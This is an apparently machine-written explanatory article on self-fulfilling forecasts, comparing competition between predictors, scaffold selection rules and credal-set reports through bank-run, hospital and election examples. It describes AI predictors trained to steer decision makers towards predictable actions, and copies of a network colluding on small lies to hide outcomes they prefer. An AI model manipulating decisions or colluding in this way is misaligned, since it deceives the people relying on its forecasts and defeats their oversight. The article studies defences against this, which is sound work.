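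Hudson's theorem generalises this example. It shows that every equilibrium leads to the best action and that each predictor's forecast for that action is true. The proof starts from the fact that every predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero. If an overrated action were chosen, some predictor could correct its own forecast without changing the choice and earn more than zero. If all the predictors underrated the best action, one of them could report the truth, get the action chosen, and earn more than zero.

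A decision maker may not want to rely on the most favourable forecast alone. With two predictors, averaging their forecasts also works if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected utility theory. With three or more predictors, a single honest one may be unable to move the average far enough. An earlier version of Hudson's paper shows that averaging still works if predictors can coordinate, because a group can expose a lie and share the gain.

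In his uniqueness theorem, Hudson proved that any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and gives these guarantees must have the zero-sum form, apart from a term that a predictor's own report can't affect. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build the competition in deliberately.

The theorems assume that the predictors have access to the same true probabilities. Suppose one hospital predictor is uninformed and always forecasts 50%, and the hospital averages the forecasts. The uninformed predictor's Brier loss is always 0.25, so competing against it only adds a constant to the informed predictor's ordinary score. If the informed predictor reports the true probabilities, the patients receive care and its expected score is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it falsely reports that care would leave the risk at 95%, the averages are 72.5%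 with care and 70% without. The hospital then withholds care and the predictor's expected score rises to 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so it is again rewarded for steering the decision.

### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the mechanism in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose actions with high predicted utility, but had some chance of choosing any action. The predictors were trained with the logarithmic score, and the training gradient included the effect of their forecasts on the decision, so ordinary training rewarded manipulation.

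Hudson compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In one, the predictor competed against a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. In the other, random changes to the network produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed against each other.

With ordinary training, the predictor became most accurate about the action taken, because it steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. Under both forms of competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and utility kept rising. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

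The second experiment used predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked better than removing the incentive to manipulate, and the difference was statistically significant. Competition against an identical copy worked only about as well as removing the incentive. The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added more predictors or first trained the network on historical data.

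These predictors stayed honest even though they had slightly different information, which is some evidence that the mechanism tolerates small disagreements. But every conditional question in the simulation had exactly one correct answer, so the experiments don't show how competing predictors would choose among several correct answers.

### Whether competition picks a fixed point

Suppose two predictors compete on the original question about the bank. The first publishes a forecast, and the second sees it and privately submits its own. The second has the same role as the rival in no-regret learning, so under the Brier loss the first predictor's expected joint score is minus its squared error. All three correct forecasts score zero, and any other forecast scores below zero.

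Competition removes the reward for exaggeration and the advantage of the outer fixed points over the middle one, but it doesn't determine which correct forecast the first predictor will publish. If anything, it leaves the predictor more freedom than the ordinary Brier loss, under which 0.5 scored much worse than the other two fixed points.

Hudson's conditional design lets the decision maker choose between forecasts by treating each possible announcement as an action. The predictors estimate the probability of a run under each announcement, and the decision maker picks the one with the best expected result. A decision maker who wants few runs will prefer announcing 0.059 to announcing 0.941. But they would prefer announcing 0 to either, because it lowers the probability of a run to 0.05. That announcement would be false, so the decision maker also needs a rule that the announcement must be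 correct.

Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed to search a set of actions grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. If the actions are the 101 announcements from 0% to 100%, repeated halving takes about seven comparisons.

The guarantee weakens if both predictors value a run. Suppose they agree to report the false estimate from the earlier example, 0.159 for an announcement of 0.059, so the decision maker releases 0.941. A predictor that broke the agreement and reported its true estimate would gain 0.01 in joint score, the square of the other's error, but would lower the probability of a run by 88 percentage points. It would therefore keep the agreement if it valued a run at more than about 0.011 points.

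The hospital's predictors would need a much stronger shared preference. To have the care withheld, they must claim that it leaves the risk of death above 90%, when the true risk is 20%. If they claim 91%, a predictor that told the truth would gain about 0.50 points and lower the probability of death by 70 percentage points. The agreement would hold only if each predictor valued a death at more than about 0.72 points. Competition therefore protects best against steering that requires a large lie, but predictors may need only a small lie to hide a fixed point.

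Copies of one network might keep such an agreement even when breaking it would improve a copy's score. If each copy expects the other to reason as it does, it may not consider being the only one to tell the truth. Coordination helped with averaging when the predictors cared only about their scores, but it becomes dangerous when they share a preference about the outcome.

On the original question about the bank, the predictors don't even need to agree. If the first predictor prefers a run, it can publish 0.941, which is correct once announced. A second predictor that prefers calm then gains nothing by reporting a different number.

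## Fixing the choice by a published rule or reporting a set

If a developer keeps the original question about the bank, three forecasts would each be correct. Bengio and colleagues use a written rule in the scaffold to determine which one the public sees. Heitzig would have the system report a set of probabilities, so that it never has to pick one.

### How the scaffold searches and picks

The scaffold asks the predictor what would happen after each number it might release, and looks for a q that satisfies

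q = Q(y | x, do(q)).

Here Q(y | x, do(q)) is the predictor's estimate of the probability that event y occurs in context x if the scaffold releases q. This is the performative consistency constraint, the fixed-point condition with the predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction function.

This design releases numbers with limited precision, so often none of them is an exact solution and the scaffold needs a tolerance. Suppose it works to two decimal places and accepts any number that matches the estimate after rounding. For the bank, it would accept 0.06, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.94. It would accept 0.49 and 0.51 because the curve is close to the diagonal there, so each forecast is wrong by only about a third of a percentage point.

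Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every selection the scaffold makes. Acceptable criteria include the training loss, calibration on fixed data, static test suites, the remaining gap between q and the estimate, and the predicted probability of a specified harm. The training loss and calibration can't separate the five candidates because the same predictor produced them all. Choosing the smallest gap would select 0.50, but only because 0.5 is a round number and the other two fixed points are not. Half the banks that received this forecast would suffer a run. If the specified harm is a run, the harm criterion would select 0.06.

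When no number satisfies the constraint, the scaffold chooses the forecast with the smallest gap, but in the deposit-guarantee example the gaps at 0.499 and 0.5 are almost equal. A scaffold could treat all forecasts within one percentage point of the smallest gap as tied and then apply the harm criterion, which would reject every forecast below 0.5 because those forecasts make a run nine times as likely. The published rule should therefore state the order of the criteria and the size of the tolerance.

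### What the unique estimate rests on

Bengio and colleagues argue that the choice among fixed points arises only in the scaffold, because the predictor's target is the posterior probability, which is unique for each question whose premise has a positive probability. When a question includes do(q), the predictor also has to estimate how readers will react to q.

A question can also not specify which answer will be released, as with "Will there be a run?" Its posterior is still unique, but it is an average of f(q) over the numbers the scaffold might release, weighted by how likely the predictor thinks each one is. The training data can't contain a future release, so the weights come from the prior over the system's own outputs, adjusted by any records about the scaffold and its earlier releases.

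If the predictor assigns equal probability to every release between 0 and 1, its answer for the bank is 0.5, which is a fixed point only because the curve is symmetric. If bad news adds 0.05 to the curve, the answer becomes 0.55. Publishing 0.55 would raise the probability of a run to 0.617, so a unique estimate can still be wrong once released. In the earlier case, where the predictor assigns probability 1 to the scaffold releasing 0.941, the prior acts as an unwritten selection rule.

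The paper's definitions leave some doubt about which kind of question supplies the released number. In the definition of the harm caused by a release, the number is the scaffold's solution to the consistency constraint. In the definition of the guarded predictor, the system the safety theorem covers, it is Q(y | x), the reply to the open question. The two agree if the predictor is certain that the scaffold will release a particular fixed point. With the uniform prior and the bad news, they differ, because the reply to the open question is 0.55, which does not satisfy the constraint.

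Past releases can also determine the weights. Suppose a flaw in the search makes a scaffold release 0.941 for several hundred banks in its first year. If the developers add these releases to the next training set as ordinary records, the new predictor will predict a release of 0.941 and give that number as its answer to the open question, even if somebody has since repaired the search. To avoid this, the scaffold should take its number only from the do(q) questions. Publishing the rule also helps, because the predictor can then learn which number will be released.

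### What a rule based on harm inherits

For the bank, a rule that selects the forecast with the least predicted harm gives 0.059, and only a very large error in the harm estimates could change this choice. The rule is more sensitive to errors in f. In an earlier example, overstating f by six points was enough to hide the lower fixed points.

The harm estimates matter more when the candidate forecasts have similar risks. In the close election described earlier, forecasts of 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97 for candidate A would each be correct if announced. Suppose the specified harm is civil unrest, with a true probability of 2.0% after a forecast of 0.97 and 2.2% after a forecast of 0.03. The scaffold should announce 0.97, and A would very probably win. But if the predictor estimated the risk after a forecast of 0.97 at 2.3%, the scaffold would announce 0.03 and B would very probably win. An auditor would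 need about 8,700 comparable elections to show that the 2.3% estimate was wrong by two standard errors.

Even with perfect estimates, this rule would decide who governs by a difference of a fifth of a percentage point in unrest. The criterion is explicit and anyone can audit it, but voters might reasonably object to it. Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of harmful event as a normative decision for people and don't claim to have solved it. The choice can be difficult even in the bank example. If a reassuring forecast keeps depositors in a bank that is hiding bad loans, its losses may grow until it fails. A rule that counts only this month's runs would leave out those losses.

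### Why a set needs a stronger condition

Heitzig objects to any rule that selects a single forecast by its consequences or another outside objective. In his startup example, the founder's question gives no reason to prefer any one of the forecasts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 over the others. In his 2026 preprint, he proposes that the system report a credal set, which is a set of probabilities, instead of a single number.

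Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) define credal sets in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* as closed, convex sets of probability distributions. For a yes-or-no event, such a set is an interval that includes its endpoints. Heitzig begins with arbitrary sets of numbers between 0 and 1 and turns to intervals later.

Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the system reports the set C. When C has one member, f(C) is the reaction function. Reporting the empty set ∅ amounts to giving no answer, so f(∅) is the baseline.

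An obvious requirement is that f(C) should belong to C, so that what happens is one of the reported possibilities. Heitzig finds three faults with it:

- There may be no smallest set that satisfies it. For the startup, {0.1} and {0.9} both do, but they have no member in common, so the system would still have to choose between them.
- It covers only the reaction to the whole set. A reader who is told "0.1 or 0.9" may settle on one of the two and act on that.
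- The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always satisfies it, although it tells the reader nothing.

He therefore requires *strong self-consistency*:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The right-hand side is the set of probabilities that result when readers adopt any subset C′ of the report and act on it. The equation requires the report to contain exactly these probabilities.

A narrower reading can still be wrong. If a report for the bank includes 0.30 and depositors settle on that number, the probability of a run becomes 0.244. Strong self-consistency guarantees only that 0.244 is also in the report. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, the report must also contain the baseline. For the bank, {0.059} is therefore not strongly self-consistent, even though 0.059 is correct when announced alone.

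### The smallest self-consistent set

Define an operator that turns one set into another:

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

A set C is strongly self-consistent exactly when F(C) = C. Enlarging C gives it more subsets, so F(C) can only grow or stay the same. This holds for any f, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem there is a smallest set with F(C) = C.

To prove this, call a set C closed under reactions if F(C) ⊆ C. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 is one example. Let M be the intersection of all such sets. If C is one of them, M ⊆ C, so F(M) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. This holds for every such C, so F(M) ⊆ M. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M), so F(M) is closed under reactions and must contain M. Hence F(M) = M. Every other strongly self-consistent set is also closed under reactions, so it contains M.

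Heitzig proposes that the system always report M. If the forecast has no influence, M contains only the ordinary probability. The rule also treats an event and its opposite alike. If depositors read a forecast of "no run" as the mirror image of a forecast of a run, the system reports mirror-image sets for the two events, whereas the "lowest number" rule gave contradictory forecasts.

A smallest self-consistent set exists even when no single forecast is correct. In the deposit guarantee example, suppose the baseline is 0.30 and people react only to the midpoint of a reported set. The probability of a run is 0.30 without a report, 0.9 if the midpoint is below 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. The smallest self-consistent set is {0.1, 0.3, 0.9}.

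The system can build M by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. For the bank, this gives {0.30}, then {0.30, 0.244}. The next stage adds 0.185 (the reaction to 0.244 alone) and the reaction to the pair. Each stage is finite, but a set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets, so the stages can have up to 1, 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 members.

The process may also approach a number without reaching it at any finite stage, as the bank's corrections do with 0.059. Heitzig therefore restricts the reports to closed sets, which contain the limits of their members. The process then leads to the smallest closed solution if f is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the reported set changes the reaction only slightly.

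### The startup example

To calculate a report for the startup, Heitzig has to specify how people react to sets. Let g(p) be the chance of success after a single forecast p. It rises from 0.05 to 0.95, and of its three fixed points only 0.8 is unstable. If the reported set has midpoint m and width w, the chance of success is

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

A wide report unsettles the founder and moves her chance of success towards the baseline of 0.4. If she hears "between 0.1 and 0.9", her chance is about 0.41.

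The smallest self-consistent set consists of all numbers from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. The process starts from the baseline, 0.40. Announcing 0.40 alone gives 0.31, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together gives 0.27. A finer calculation produces more gaps, so they don't come from rounding. The set contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the baseline lies below the unstable point and the process never crosses it.

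A founder who receives this report would not learn that a forecast of 0.90 could also have come true. Heitzig therefore offers an *even-handed* version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every forecast that would be correct on its own. For the startup, that set is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

He describes the choice between the two versions as a real modelling decision, between saying as little as possible and treating all the self-fulfilling forecasts alike. Somebody has to make it before the system goes into use, so the system can't make it separately for each founder.

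### From the baseline to an equilibrium

The result is simpler if every report must be an interval. Combining two reports then means taking the smallest interval that covers both, which fills the gaps. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there, under two conditions:

- The reaction to single forecasts, g, is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises.
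- Reactions don't overshoot. The reaction to a set C always lies between the lowest and highest values of g(p) for the numbers p in C.

The startup example violates the no-overshoot condition because a wide report pulls the result towards 0.4 even when all the single reactions lie on one side of 0.4.

The bank's curve is continuous and never falls. Suppose the no-overshoot condition also holds, as it would if depositors reacted to the midpoint of the interval. With a baseline of 0.30, the calculation starts at 0.30 and extends the interval down to 0.244, then 0.185, 0.131 and on towards 0.059. The system reports "between 0.059 and 0.30". If depositors react to the midpoint, 0.18, the probability of a run is 0.127, which is inside the interval.

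Because the conditions reduce the problem to single forecasts, the system needs only the baseline and the original curve. Without these conditions, it might need an estimate for every possible report. If probabilities are whole percentages, there are 101 single forecasts, 5,151 intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets. But to check the no-overshoot condition, someone has to study how people react to intervals as well as to single forecasts.

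Rounding the endpoints outwards makes the calculation stop after finitely many steps. With two decimal places, the lower end of the bank's interval moves from 0.30 to 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, where it stays. The report becomes "between 0.05 and 0.30", which is slightly wider than the exact interval, without overstating the precision.

Heitzig extends the method to events with more outcomes, where the report is a region instead of an interval. The computation required grows quickly. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for a forecast with two free probabilities, his finite version describes each region by its extent in about 1.4 million directions.

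An interval can also be wide when the system has no choice to make. The mirror-image curve for a traffic jam has only one correct forecast, 0.5. The curve falls, so the interval theorem doesn't apply, but the construction still produces a self-consistent interval. If the baseline is 0.30 and reactions don't overshoot, the smallest one runs from 0.059 to 0.941. Bengio and colleagues' scaffold would find the single correct forecast and release it. For questions like this one, reporting a set gives up a precise answer without removing any discretion.

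### Small errors near the unstable point

The bank's smallest interval depends on which side of 0.5 the baseline lies:

| Baseline | Reported interval | Probability of a run if depositors react to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.059 to 0.30 | 0.127 |
| 0.49 | 0.059 to 0.49 | 0.216 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.941 | 0.784 |

If the true baseline is 0.49 and the predictor estimates it at 0.51, the system reports an alarming interval instead of a reassuring one. Both intervals are self-consistent, so later events would not expose the mistake. The error could be accidental or come from a hidden preference for bank runs. An auditor would need data from about 2,500 similar banks with no forecast for the 0.02 error to equal two standard errors.

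An error in f can have the same effect. Suppose bad news adds 0.05 to the curve, while the baseline is still 0.30. The unstable point is then at 0.333, above the baseline, so the correct report is "between 0.167 and 0.30". If the predictor overestimates the whole curve by one percentage point, both lower fixed points disappear from its estimates, and the system reports "between 0.30 and 1".

The rule therefore removes discretion only once its inputs are fixed. Heitzig defends leaving out the fixed points on the far side of the unstable point because someone who starts at the baseline and keeps correcting never reaches them. But the depositors see only one report, and the corrections happen only in the scaffold's calculation. If the scaffold announced 0.941 at the outset, that forecast would come true whatever the baseline was.

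He also rejects an interval from the baseline to the *nearest* stable fixed point. If the startup's baseline were 0.6, that point would be 0.9. But announcing 0.6 gives a 0.54 chance of success, which is outside the interval, so reporting the interval would not be self-consistent.

A system that is uncertain about the baseline can start from a range. If the range is 0.49 to 0.51, the calculation gives a report of 0.059 to 0.941. The report no longer flips from one side to the other, but a small change in the starting range can still change it abruptly. A starting range of 0.41 to 0.49 gives a report of 0.059 to 0.49, and raising the upper end of the starting range to 0.51 more than doubles the width of the report.

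The even-handed version avoids most of this sensitivity because it includes the fixed points on both sides. In the example with bad news, the one-point error changes the report only from "between 0.167 and 1" to "between 0.30 and 1". The original bank's even-handed interval is 0.059 to 0.941 for any baseline in that range.

### Comparing the rules

The table applies the main rules to the original bank, with a baseline of 0.30 and depositors who react to the midpoint of an interval:

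| Rule | Report | Probability of a run | What can still sway the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least predicted harm | 0.059 | 0.059 | The definition of harm, the harm estimates and f |
| Stable answer nearest to the baseline | 0.059 | 0.059 | The baseline and f |
| Random choice between stable answers | 0.059 or 0.941 | 0.5 on average | f, which determines the candidates |
| Smallest interval | 0.059 to 0.30 | 0.127 | The baseline and f |
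| Even-handed interval | 0.059 to 0.941 | 0.5 | Mainly f |
| Abstention | None | 0.30 | The decision when to abstain |

The least-harm rule is the most useful for the bank, because nearly everybody wants to avoid a run and the forecast is precise. It is also the hardest to audit, because an auditor has to check the harm estimates as well as f. The public also has to accept the definition of harm, and for an election, no definition is likely to be widely accepted.

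Choosing the answer nearest to the baseline avoids judging outcomes, and anybody with the baseline and the curve can check it. With a baseline of 0.30, the rule gives 0.059 only if it specifies stable answers, because the nearest fixed point is 0.5, which is unstable. The rule also tends to preserve whatever people already expect. A bank with nervous depositors and a baseline of 0.55 would receive a forecast of 0.941, although 0.059 would also have been correct.

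Random choice is easy to audit if the scaffold uses a public lottery. The predictor's preferences cannot influence the draw, although false estimates can still remove a candidate forecast from it. Random choice leads to about fifty bank runs per hundred banks, compared with six under the least-harm rule. In an election, a lottery favours neither politician, but few voters would want a forecaster's lottery to decide the result.

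An auditor can recompute either kind of interval from the same curve. Heitzig suggests choosing the smallest set in the step that Bengio and colleagues leave to the scaffold, because the only parameter of this criterion is the kind of set allowed. Their scaffold releases either one number or the "no prediction" symbol, so it would need a new output format. The predictor would also have to estimate reactions to sets. It can still learn from ordinary scores, because each estimate is a single probability even though the scaffold reports a set.

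Abstention needs no estimate of f once somebody has decided which questions to refuse, but that decision can favour someone. A system that releases a forecast of 0.059 for a partner's bank and none for a rival's leaves the rival with five times the risk. Abstaining may also alarm depositors. If the published rule is to abstain whenever several forecasts would come true, depositors who see "no prediction" learn that a run could be self-fulfilling, and the baseline risk may rise.

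Bengio and colleagues limit their safety analysis to settings where withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that other settings need a separate analysis. The bank case needs one, because giving no forecast is more dangerous than forecasting 0.059.

### Who acts on a wide set

A wide set leaves the choice to its readers. Suppose a depositor loses $2 in interest for every $100 she withdraws early, and $20 for every $100 she leaves in the bank if there is a run. Withdrawing is better if the probability of a run is above 0.10. If the forecast is 0.059, she does better to leave her money in. If the forecast is the interval from 0.059 to 0.30, the probability could be above or below 0.10, so she has to decide on some other basis, such as how cautious she is.

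Her decision and those of the other depositors determine what happens. If they all react to the upper end of that interval, the probability of a run is 0.244, and if they all react to the lower end, it is 0.059. With the even-handed interval, the corresponding probabilities are 0.941 and 0.059.

Most depositors would probably hear about the interval secondhand. If an editor shortened "between 6% and 94%" to "as high as 94%", the report could cause a run, whereas "as low as 6%" could prevent it. Either result would fall inside the reported interval. The editor would then be making the choice between outcomes that the system avoided, perhaps without realising it.

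The scaffold could instead send wide sets to someone with authority to act on them. Heitzig suggests using a set of harm estimates in the guardrail, which would then release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision. For example, if the limit on the probability of a run is 0.20, the guardrail could release an answer whose whole interval is below the limit, withhold one whose whole interval is above it, and defer when the interval contains 0.20. The architecture in *AI Safety* already allows for deferral, since its deployment layer can ask for further verification or human approval before it acts.

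For the bank, that person might be a supervisor, who could arrange emergency credit before anybody publishes a forecast. She could also announce 0.059 herself, because it is correct and prevents most runs. She would then be using the same discretion that Heitzig wants to take away from the system, but she would be using it openly, and a court or a parliament could ask her to explain her choice.
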